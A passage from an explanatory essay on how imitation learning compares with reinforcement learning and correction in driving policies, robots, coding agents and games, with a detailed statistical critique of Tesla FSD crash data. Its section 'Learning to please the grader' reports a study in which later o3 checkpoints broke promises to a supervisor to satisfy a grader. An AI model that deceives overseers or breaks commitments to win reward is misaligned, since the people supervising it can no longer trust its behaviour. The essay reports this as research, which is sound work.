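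A defender of imitation can reply that human vices are at least familiar, and that developers can choose their models' training data. The experiments with added text support this, but the shipping office shows that a little contrary data can undo the benefit. Bengio and colleagues would rather build a system that isn't an agent. Their safeguards include training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, and limiting it to hypothetical questions. Their paper is a research proposal, so it doesn't settle whether such a system would stay free of goals as it became more capable.

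### Mistaking its own words for evidence

Ortega and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if every demonstrator were honest. An expert's actions are evidence of what the expert knows. A model trained only to predict will treat the actions it chooses itself as the same kind of evidence, even though they provide none.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. In the recordings, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator without that knowledge picks a box at random. Because the chosen box always held a prize in the recordings, the imitator then predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half.

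They also simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, change by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2

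so losing makes it more confident in machine 3. If it ignores its own choice and learns only from the result, the factor is 1/3, as it should be. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the imitator that counted its own choices got stuck on a wrong machine twice. The one that ignored them had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of all three.

More recordings don't solve this problem, because they all come from experts who knew the answer. One remedy is to collect the expert's answers while the learner acts, as DAgger does. The problem differs from causal confusion, where the policy relies on the wrong cue in the recordings, because here the predictions are right for the expert and become wrong only when the imitator acts.

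Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal a lot about the hidden facts. A user who corrects a chatbot provides such information, yet in the paper's opening example an imagined fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said the menu is tacos. The mathematics is sound, but the paper's experiment is the slot-machine game, which doesn't measure how often real language models make this mistake. The researchers also warn that if a model's output ends up in a later training set, the next model would learn the earlier model's guesses as if they came from people who knew the answer.

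## Experiments that add correction and reinforcement learning to imitation

Researchers separate the effects of imitation from those of later training by training several versions of a system and comparing them on the same tasks.

### A penalty for near misses

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained driving policies for Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their combined policy maximises

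E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

where s is the situation and a the action. The second term is the behaviour-cloning objective, and λ sets its weight. The first is the total reward R that the policy can expect when it drives in simulation, with γ (0.92) reducing the weight of later rewards. The reward covers only safety. It is zero until the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and becomes more negative as the gap closes. At 40 centimetres from a parked van, the penalty is 0.6 per step. Nobody has to write a formula for good driving in general, because the policy gets its manners and its sense of convention from the human recordings.

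The researchers ranked scenes by how likely an existing planning program was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows how often policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes hit something or left the road.

| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
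| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation and learns to make its driving hard to tell apart from a person's. On the hardest scenes, the combined policy had 38% fewer failures than this method, which is the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than plain cloning. On all scenes, it did no better than closed-loop imitation. The combined policy also covered less distance, which left fewer chances to crash. The shorter distance can't fully explain the reduction in failures, because the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone covered even less distance and failed more often.

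The choice of training scenes also made a large difference. A policy cloned from 6.4 million scenes of every kind failed in 9.7% of the hardest scenes. A policy cloned from 400,000 difficult scenes failed in only 5.8% of them, without any reinforcement learning.

The reward also affected which failures remained. Among 40 failures of each policy, the combined policy had 10 sideswipes and road departures, compared with 24 for closed-loop imitation. But it had seven collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, while closed-loop imitation had none. The reward did not include lane discipline. In another 15 cases, other road users replaying a recording ran into the policy's car, which may be due more to the simulator than to the policy.

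Later driving research found similar results. In *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), the best cloned policy had a very low one-step prediction error but consistently failed in difficult simulated scenes. A policy trained on recorded driving with a score attached was far more robust. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, argue that reinforcement learning applied after imitation can make a policy drift, and they run the two side by side instead.

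*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains driving policies without imitation, by trial and error among copies of themselves. Human recordings supply only the traffic scenes. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of the agents reached their goals and 0.44% collided. Avoiding simulated crashes therefore doesn't require human demonstrations. Driving among people may be harder, because they don't behave like copies of the policy.

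### Corrections that come too late

Drivers who take over from the machine provide the kind of corrections DAgger requires, but they often react late. In *Improving While Deployed*, the driving network learns to predict the next six seconds of driving. If a driver takes over four seconds into a six-second recording, the first four seconds show the network's mistake and the last two show the correction. A network that copies the whole recording learns to make the mistake and then recover from it.

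The researchers therefore moved the human corrections 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and added altered versions of the network's own plans as alternatives. A separate scoring network ranked these alternatives. If one scored clearly better than what had happened on the road, it became the new example to copy. This replaced about a third of the examples from the six seconds before a takeover.

In 587 difficult simulated scenes, the deployed network succeeded 70.9% of the time. Direct copying of the takeover recordings raised this to 75.3%, and copying the improved examples raised it to 81.6%. The gain depends heavily on the settings. When corrections could be moved in time by at most one and a half seconds, the success rate was only 75.9% in a nearly identical set of scenes. People still supplied the shape of many manoeuvres, but the network learned to perform them at times when no person had.

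A program can also supply the corrections. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane and follow the vehicle ahead but can't turn at junctions. They counted how many of 433 simulated scenes ended in a road departure, a wrong route or a collision for which the policy was at fault.

| Version | Failed scenes | Front collisions |
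|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 247 | 38 |
| After training on human driving logs | 91 | 15 |
| After training on its own mistakes as well | 35 | 15 |
| Final version without the speed rule | 103 | 76 |

The first improvement came partly from imitation and partly from telling the system its route for the first time. The second came from having the policy drive in simulation while a program with access to the map calculated how to steer back whenever the policy strayed. More imitation did not help in a test on an earlier version, where adding the human drivers' recordings from the same training scenes lowered the average score.

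The corrections taught the policy to steer but not to brake. To avoid hitting the car in front, the system relied on openpilot's existing estimate of where that car was and a hand-written rule that limited speed accordingly. Human demonstrations, a map program and this rule would therefore all have contributed to any good crash record the system had on public roads.

### Robots that practise

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied a similar combination to real robots at Physical Intelligence. After pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the policy learns a particular job in four steps:

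1. It trains on demonstrations of the job.
2. It attempts the job many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns from all these attempts to predict how far the robot is from finishing, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
4. The policy trains again on everything, with each action marked as good or bad according to whether it improved that prediction enough. When the robot goes to work, the policy is told to produce good actions.

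The prediction helps to find the cause of a failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can't insert the portafilter, the handle that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The cause may be a bad grip many seconds earlier. A policy that imitated the whole attempt would repeat the bad grip, but the prediction lets the policy learn to avoid it.

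Practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Espresso ended with a success rate above 90%. If its failures fell from about 20% to 10%, its success rate rose by only an eighth, so most of the doubling must have come from speed. The announcement also says that the espresso success rate more than doubled, which is impossible starting from 80%, so it presumably refers to a different comparison. One would also expect practice to improve speed most, because operators work slowly by remote control, and Amin and colleagues say that corrections can fix large mistakes but not a robot's overall pace.

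Two of the tests used no human corrections. In the first, two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts increased the number folded per hour by 50%. In the second, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. People judged the results and set up the next attempt, but no longer showed the robot how to fold.

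These comparisons measure the benefit of practice on the job, not of reinforcement learning as a whole, because the starting policy had already learned from good and bad marks in pre-training. In box assembly, successes per hour doubled after two rounds, but the robot had both corrections and practice, so their separate contributions are unknown.

### A teacher for language agents

In the DAgger experiment by Li, Qiang and colleagues, small language models learned to fix bugs in real software projects. During training, the student and a larger teacher model took turns at random, with the student acting more often as training went on. At every step, the teacher supplied the action it would take. The table shows the share of 466 tasks that each student solved.

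| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher grades every word | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, and DAgger added 20 to 30 solved tasks. Reinforcement learning hardly helped, unlike in the robot experiments. It used fewer training tasks, so the comparison isn't quite even. Another reason is that a model that almost always fails gets very little information from a score for success. The robots had already learned from demonstrations to do their jobs reasonably well before they began to practise.

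Human programming reached the students only second-hand, through the teacher's own training.

### AlphaGo and AlphaStar

The best-known examples of going beyond imitation come from games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network for AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games. After further training against earlier versions of itself, the network beat the imitation-only version in more than 80% of games. The complete system also searched ahead, and the imitation-only network was better than the stronger one at suggesting moves to search. The researchers attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves.

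*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that an imitation-only version of AlphaStar was rated above 84% of ranked human players, and that the final version, after reinforcement learning, was rated above 99.8%. Throughout reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the imitation policy. This helped it explore and kept it from forgetting the range of strategies people use.

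### Choosing whom to copy

Developers can also improve an imitator through imitation alone, by choosing demonstrators more selectively. In AlphaStar's imitation phase, researchers first trained the policy on 971,000 recorded games, then trained it further on only 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. In one type of match, its win rate against the game's strongest standard computer opponent rose from 87% to 96%.

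Tesla's "Golden Manual" programme applies the same idea to driving, with about 2 million miles driven by trained drivers in Europe, roughly a third of the mileage in Waymo's scaling study. Selecting demonstrations can remove bad habits that most drivers share, whereas copying the majority would preserve them.

A policy trained this way still learns from people, but from a small group following instructions. The benefit is hard for outsiders to measure. None of the studies summarised in Tesla's European application compares the system with an otherwise identical one trained only on ordinary drivers.

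### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the score measures, and a model may learn to optimize for the score itself. This is normally hard to detect, because a model that optimizes for helpfulness and one that optimizes for a high score both produce the rewarded behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

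Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a situation where keeping the promise meant failing the task. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The documents did not make it dishonest, because it had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of them.

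A later model might simply absorb the documents better, so the researchers tested conflicts between different authorities' preferences about programming style. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against company leaders. This makes better absorption an unlikely explanation, though the increase was weak or uncertain in some of the tests. The method is also imperfect. On a model deliberately trained to please users, its results leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

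All the o3 versions had already had some reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with pure imitation. They also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. But the result shows a change in what the model learns from people. An imitator keeps promises about as often as the people in its data do. The late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about who was marking its work.

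Training a driving network directly to raise its score can also make it perform worse, even if it has no beliefs about graders. *Improving While Deployed* trained its driving network to get higher marks from a scoring network, and it succeeded in 77.3% of scenes, compared with 81.6% when the scoring network only chose which examples to copy. The paper suggests that the driving network may have moved towards paths unlike those the scoring network had learned to judge.

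## Crash rates of cars that learned from human drivers

Tesla says the core of FSD (Supervised) is a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Customers in North America drove 1.9 billion miles with the system between January and October 2025. That is enough driving for researchers to count serious crashes directly; the simulated tests were too small for that. Tesla published the counts by type of road in its European dashboard, so anyone can repeat the main calculations.

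### What counts as a collision

Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. A "minor" collision sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Both categories include crashes that someone else caused.

These definitions work better for crashes between cars than for crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. If a two-tonne car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h, so even a fatal collision could fall outside both categories. The same gap exists for human-driven cars, so it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, but the collision rates are a poor measure of safety for pedestrians and cyclists.

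A crash counts against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. Without this rule, a crash would count as manual driving if the driver took over just beforehand.

Tesla compares FSD with two groups of Teslas that people drove themselves. One group has active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The other lacks them and consists mostly of Model S and Model X cars from the company's early years. The FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer.

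The size of the reduction in crashes with FSD depends heavily on the comparison group. Tesla's largest claimed reductions, 71% to 90%, come from comparing FSD with people driving the old cars, who had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles, or 1.18 per million miles. People driving cars with active safety features but without FSD had 0.51 per million, less than half that rate.

Cars with active safety features make a fairer comparison, but this group covers 25 billion miles in ten months, which is most of the driving that Tesla owners do in North America. It therefore includes many cars older than those in the FSD group and many owners who never use FSD.

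### Adjusting for the type of road

The table shows major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. Arterials are important through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads lead only to particular addresses.

| Road type | FSD: collisions / million miles driven | FSD rate per million miles | Manual: collisions / million miles driven | Manual rate per million miles | Rate ratio |
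|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 / 1,206 | 0.118 | 2,430 / 11,409 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 29 / 201 | 0.144 | 1,153 / 2,511 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 162 / 423 | 0.383 | 6,275 / 8,258 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 49 / 82 | 0.597 | 2,810 / 2,812 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 382 / 1,912 | 0.200 | 12,668 / 24,990 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

The ratio for all roads, 0.39, is lower than the ratio on three of the four road types because highways, where crashes are rare, account for 63% of FSD's miles but only 46% of manual miles. Part of FSD's apparent advantage therefore comes from where drivers use it.

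To remove this effect, suppose that FSD had driven the manual drivers' miles on each type of road, with its own crash rate for that type. The expected number of major collisions would be

0.118 × 11,409 + 0.144 × 2,511 + 0.383 × 8,258 + 0.597 × 2,812 ≈ 6,550

The manual drivers had 12,668, so the adjusted rate ratio is 6,550 / 12,668, or about 0.52. This reduces FSD's advantage from 61% fewer major collisions to 48% fewer. For minor collisions, the same calculation raises the ratio from 0.39 to 0.48.

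With 382 collisions, chance adds little uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio is about 0.46 to 0.58. This interval covers only random variation in the number of crashes. Differences between the two groups that road type doesn't capture are a larger source of uncertainty.

### Weather, drivers and supervision

Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day or the complexity of the situation in its fleet-wide data. It warns that these factors could affect when drivers choose to use FSD, and that its results are associations rather than estimates of cause and effect.

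A simple example shows how such choices could matter. Suppose that hard conditions, such as darkness with heavy rain, triple the crash rate for everyone, and that they make up 30% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles. If FSD were exactly as safe as a person in all conditions, the average rates would be

- manual: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6
- FSD: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

The rate ratio would be 0.75, so FSD would seem to prevent a quarter of crashes even though it prevented none. For this effect alone to produce the observed ratio of 0.52, hard conditions would have to make up 46% of manual miles and none of the FSD miles. Weather and light alone seem unlikely to cause that much selection, but differences in the cars, drivers and traffic could add to it.

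One of Tesla's studies matches the cars and their owners better by comparing lane changes in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had all enabled the FSD option. Over 52 days in autumn 2025, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while human drivers had 528 in 106 million. The rate ratio of 0.01 is so far below the other results that something besides driving skill probably contributes to it.

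The 528 collisions amount to about ten a day. In October 2025, all manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 36 minor collisions a day on highways. Lane changes in part of that fleet would therefore account for more than a quarter of the total. One possible reason is that a dangerous lane change becomes manual when the driver takes over. Tesla describes the five-second rule for its main collision study but not for this one.

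The most important uncontrolled factor is the supervising driver. FSD's average of 0.2 major collisions per million miles is a rate for a machine and a human together, so it doesn't show how safe the machine would be alone. If the machine alone would have 2 per million and the driver prevents 90% of them, the result is 0.2, although the machine is about four times as dangerous as a manual driver. If it would have 0.4 and the driver prevents half, the result is also 0.2, but the machine is safer than a manual driver.

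Tesla's tests on fixed routes give some idea of how often the driver is needed. Trained safety drivers made 611 runs on six routes, one each in Amsterdam, Munich, Barcelona, Rome, Paris and Copenhagen. The routes have many difficult places, such as large roundabouts, tram lanes and busy cycle paths, and Tesla says FSD had not trained on the routes. FSD passed each encounter with such a place if the driver did not have to take over to keep the car safe or within the law.

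FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. But each run contained about 380 tests, so a 1% failure rate means nearly four failures per run, or one every 10 kilometres. Some takeovers may have been counted twice, for example at an intersection with a traffic light. The 846 failures at traffic lights alone still amount to one every 27 kilometres. FSD also failed 7% of the tests at stop signs and 6% at highway exits.

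Most of these failures would probably not have caused a crash, and ordinary roads are easier, but a system that needs a takeover this often on city routes is not yet ready to drive alone. The tests are also a poor measure of how the system handles varied roads, because the 611 runs covered only six routes and mostly repeated the same junctions.

Tesla also reports that its engineering fleet drove about a million miles with FSD in eight European countries, without a collision that it attributes to the system. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would have about one major or minor collision over that distance on the same mix of roads, so an ordinary driver would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The trained drivers who recorded Tesla's European demonstrations also had no collisions, in nearly twice the distance. This is the closest published comparison between FSD and the people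 it copied, but the sample is far too small to show a difference.

### Did more data make the system safer?

FSD's crash rates on non-highway roads fell sharply between 2024 and 2025. On urban collectors, major collisions fell from 0.67 to 0.38 per million miles, a 43% drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). The drops on arterials and local access roads were similar, at 40% and 43%, but these roads had only 10 and 14 major collisions in 2024, so either drop could be due to chance. Minor collisions fell by 40% to 43% on all three types of road, and each drop was statistically significant. Most rates for manual drivers changed little.

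Highway driving did not clearly improve. Major highway collisions rose from 0.101 to 0.118 per million miles, but this could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Minor collisions fell by 6%, which was not statistically significant either.

Tesla attributes the improvements to software updates. It doesn't disclose how much human driving each version learned from, so the crash rates can't be plotted against training data to check for a scaling law. FSD's mileage, which grew about 4.5-fold over the same period, can't substitute for that figure because those miles are mostly the machine's own driving rather than human demonstrations.

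The timing doesn't suggest a smooth scaling curve either. The table shows collisions on urban collectors.

| Period | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions per million miles | Minor collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 5.7 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| April–June 2024 | 26.9 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| July–September 2024 | 26.8 | 0.49 | 1.94 |
| October 2024 | 19.5 | 0.51 | 1.59 |
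| January–March 2025 | 90.7 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| April–June 2025 | 112.7 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| July–September 2025 | 154.8 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| October 2025 | 64.4 | 0.28 | 1.04 |

Major collisions fell most in the summer of 2024, while mileage was flat. There were few major collisions in 2024, with only 13 in the summer quarter, so the timing of this fall is uncertain. Minor collisions fell most around the turn of the year, when Tesla released version 13 of the software, and then stayed at about 1 per million miles while quarterly mileage rose by 70%. This pattern looks more like the effect of a single release than of steadily growing data.

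A new release can change the network's size, inputs and training method as well as its data. More people also used FSD over time, they used it on a larger share of city trips, and they may have become better at supervising it. To isolate the effect of data, Tesla would have to train the same network on different amounts of human driving, as Li Auto and NVIDIA did for their scaling studies, and then compare crash rates on the road. Nobody has published such a test, and letting customers drive with a deliberately weaker version would be hard to justify.

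Crashes appear to have increased in 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September in federal reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The article's growth rates imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. These counts are not adjusted for mileage, which also rose, but Motorhead, a pseudonymous critic, argues that crashes rose faster.

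Part of any rise in the average crash rate would come from people using the system more off the highway. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway grew from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the average by about 7% even if the system drove as well as before on every type of road.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety claims

The dashboard's claims are more cautious than Tesla's public statements. A company executive reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and in November 2025 Tesla claimed on its website that there were seven times fewer major collisions. Reuters published an investigation of these claims in May 2026. It interviewed 11 independent traffic experts, a former self-driving engineer and nine people who had labelled video for Tesla, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise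 Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up the findings in a letter asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to examine Tesla's statistics (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Their criticisms overlap with those in Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a detailed critique from November 2025.

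One criticism is that Tesla compares different kinds of crash. For its own cars it counts airbag deployments, but for the US average it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing. Many of those crashes set off no airbag. The senators point out that federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments.

Tesla had defended its choice in its Vehicle Safety Report before the letter appeared. It considered three federal sources and judged that the sample of towed cars came closest to its own definition of a major collision. Of the other two, one consists mostly of crashes that caused only property damage, and the other covers only fatal crashes. Tesla concedes that differences in reporting could push the US average too high or too low. But it also says it counts every vehicle in the sampled crashes. If one car in a two-car crash needs towing, both would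 then count towards the US average even if no airbag went off in either, which would make the average driver look worse.

The US figures for minor collisions add little independent evidence. Tesla estimates them by assuming that the ratio of minor to major collisions is the same nationally as in its manually driven fleet. In the dashboard, that ratio is about 3.0 for both FSD and manual driving. Comparing either with the US average will therefore give almost the same result for minor collisions as for major ones, whatever the true national figure for minor collisions is.

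The critics also object to comparing new Teslas with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. When Koopman compares FSD on highways with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, the claimed advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.8. This is a rate ratio of 0.56, almost the same as the dashboard's 0.55. Tesla itself calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, and says the US average only reinforces it. So the objections about old cars and towed cars undermine the headline claims, but not the adjusted ratio of 0.52.

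The five-second rule could affect that ratio. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was active within 30 seconds of it, and Koopman argues that drivers often need more than five seconds to deal with an unexpected danger. The senators add that dangerous driving by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a crash. But a car at 60 mph covers 800 metres in 30 seconds, so the longer window also includes crashes unrelated to the system, such as when a driver takes over to park and then hits a post.

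It would take about 360 missing crashes, nearly as many as the 382 Tesla counted, to cancel FSD's whole advantage. The federal reports show no sign of that many. Motorhead's figures imply about 350 airbag crashes from January to September 2025, compared with 322 in the dashboard for the same months. The federal total should be considerably larger, because it uses the 30-second window and covers older Teslas and Autopilot, the company's simpler assistance system. Either few crashes fall between five and 30 seconds, or the federal reports are also incomplete.

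Tesla's crash counts may well be incomplete. The data arrive automatically over a mobile connection, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received nothing because the car was too badly damaged. Tesla replies, in effect, that FSD and manual driving use the same recording system. Missing crashes don't bias the comparison between the two if both lose the same share, but they do if crashes with FSD are more often violent enough to destroy the equipment. Using the same system doesn't help the comparison with the US average, since police can report a crash whether or not the car sends data.

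The dashboard also has no separate rate for deaths, which would probably be too rare for a precise comparison by road type. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in federal records, from which Tesla had removed details. According to the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details as confidential. The senators also criticise NHTSA for not requiring companies to report how many miles their cars drive, which outsiders need to know to calculate a crash rate.

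RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD for Dutch roads in April 2026. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it verified how Tesla collected the data, had its own experts review the statistics and carried out more than 3,000 hours of tests. That answers part of Koopman's complaint that nobody outside the company can review the analysis. But the analysis still doesn't control for weather and traffic, and independent researchers still don't have the records. A spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council suggested giving the records to a university, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

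### First results from Europe and Australia

European customers have used FSD since April 2026, first in the Netherlands and then in Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Tesla's figures up to 24 August.

| Road type | FSD: collisions / million km | Manual: collisions / million km | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
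| Highway | 3 / 65.5 | 137 / 578.1 | 0.19 | about 0.04–0.6 |
| Other roads | 9 / 36.6 | 490 / 717.6 | 0.36 | about 0.16–0.7 |
| All roads | 12 / 102.1 | 627 / 1,295.7 | 0.24 | not adjusted for road type |

Tesla reports these figures as 4.1 times fewer collisions. As in North America, FSD drove a larger share of its distance on highways than manual drivers did (64% compared with 45%). Applying FSD's collision rates to the manual drivers' mix of roads raises the ratio of FSD's rate to theirs from 0.24 to 0.32, or about three times fewer collisions. With only 12 collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that includes the North American result.

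A safety ratio based on few collisions can change quickly. In July, zecar reported that FSD had driven 41.9 million highway kilometres in Europe without a collision, and that Tesla claimed it was 8.5 times safer than manual driving there. Zero collisions can't give a finite ratio, but manual drivers would have had about 8.6 collisions over that distance, so 8.5 is roughly the ratio a single FSD collision would have given. FSD then had three collisions in the next 23.6 million kilometres, and its highway advantage fell to about five times.

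The early results still favour FSD, since even the upper ends of the intervals are below 1. But they come from the first few months, which didn't include a winter, and from people keen enough to try a new system early. A committee of EU member states has yet to decide whether to approve the system across the EU. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote, and says that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

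FSD had a smaller advantage in its first full year in Australia and New Zealand. According to techAU, it covered 160 million kilometres there with one major or minor collision every 1.78 million kilometres, compared with one every 1.07 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. FSD therefore had 40% fewer collisions per kilometre, based on about 90 collisions. The figures aren't separated by road type. If drivers there chose roads as they do in North America, adjusting for road type would raise the ratio of FSD's collision rate to the manual rate from 0.60 to about 0.75, or a quarter fewer collisions.

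The Australian figures also show why collisions are a better measure of safety than the usual substitutes. Automatic emergency braking fell by 66% with FSD, harsh braking by 90% and use of the horn by 80%, but collisions fell by only 40%. A car that brakes gently and leaves the horn to its human supervisor will score well on harsh braking and horn use, however safe it is. Zurich Australia, an insurer, now offers lower premiums to drivers who use FSD. This is encouraging, but the discount is a business decision, and we can't infer the insurer's claims data from it.

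### Cars without a driver

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Some have had a safety monitor, and others drive with nobody in charge inside the car. Their record is closer to a test of the machine alone, though it is still short. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles (Fortune, 2026).

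Robotaxi crash rates can look alarming next to human ones partly because companies must report contacts so slight that a private driver would seldom mention them. The latest federal data contain 43 robotaxi reports, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. The highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In some cases, another driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

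Some of the crashes happened after a remote operator had taken over, so they aren't evidence about the learned policy. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes such collisions, including one with a dumpster at 1 mph and another with a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fleet's record, good or bad, is due to them.

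Tesla says its robotaxis drove more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026 without an injury. AutoGuide notes that this figure leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor and miles driven by test cars with a driver. Two of those test cars were in crashes with minor injuries in September.

The driverless cars have driven 3.11 million miles without an injury, but at the 95% confidence level their true rate could still be almost one injury crash per million miles. For a rough comparison, people driving Teslas on urban collector roads have 0.76 major collisions per million miles, and not all of those injure someone. The driverless cars also keep to slow streets within limited areas. Their record so far doesn't show whether they drive better or worse than a person in the same car.

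Waymo has much stronger evidence. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat to prevent mistakes. The company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (a rate ratio of 0.18). When Waymo claimed a 79% reduction in airbag crashes, Koopman described its human benchmark as much more nuanced than Tesla's.

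The gap between Waymo's 0.18 and FSD's 0.52 doesn't measure how much better Waymo's cars drive, because the two figures use different crashes and different baselines. Waymo's figure is based on injuries and compares its cars with human drivers in general. FSD's figure is based on airbag deployments and compares it with people driving Teslas that have modern safety features. Compared with old Teslas without those features, FSD's ratio would be 0.23 after adjusting for road type.

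Waymo's result shows that a driving system developed partly from human recordings can be much safer than human drivers, but imitation is not the only reason. In Waymo's experiments, reinforcement learning made cloned policies safer in simulation, and the policies in its scaling study relied on a separate system to locate other road users. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and the company decides where and in what conditions they drive. Remote staff can advise a car when its software is uncertain, though Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that these staff had not driven its cars remotely.

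Part of the cars' advantage also comes from comparing them with ordinary motorists rather than with the professional drivers who recorded the demonstrations. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's safety drivers. If such drivers average one injury crash per million miles, they would have about five or six in that distance, too few to show whether the cars are safer than the drivers they learned from.

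## What investigations of individual driving failures show

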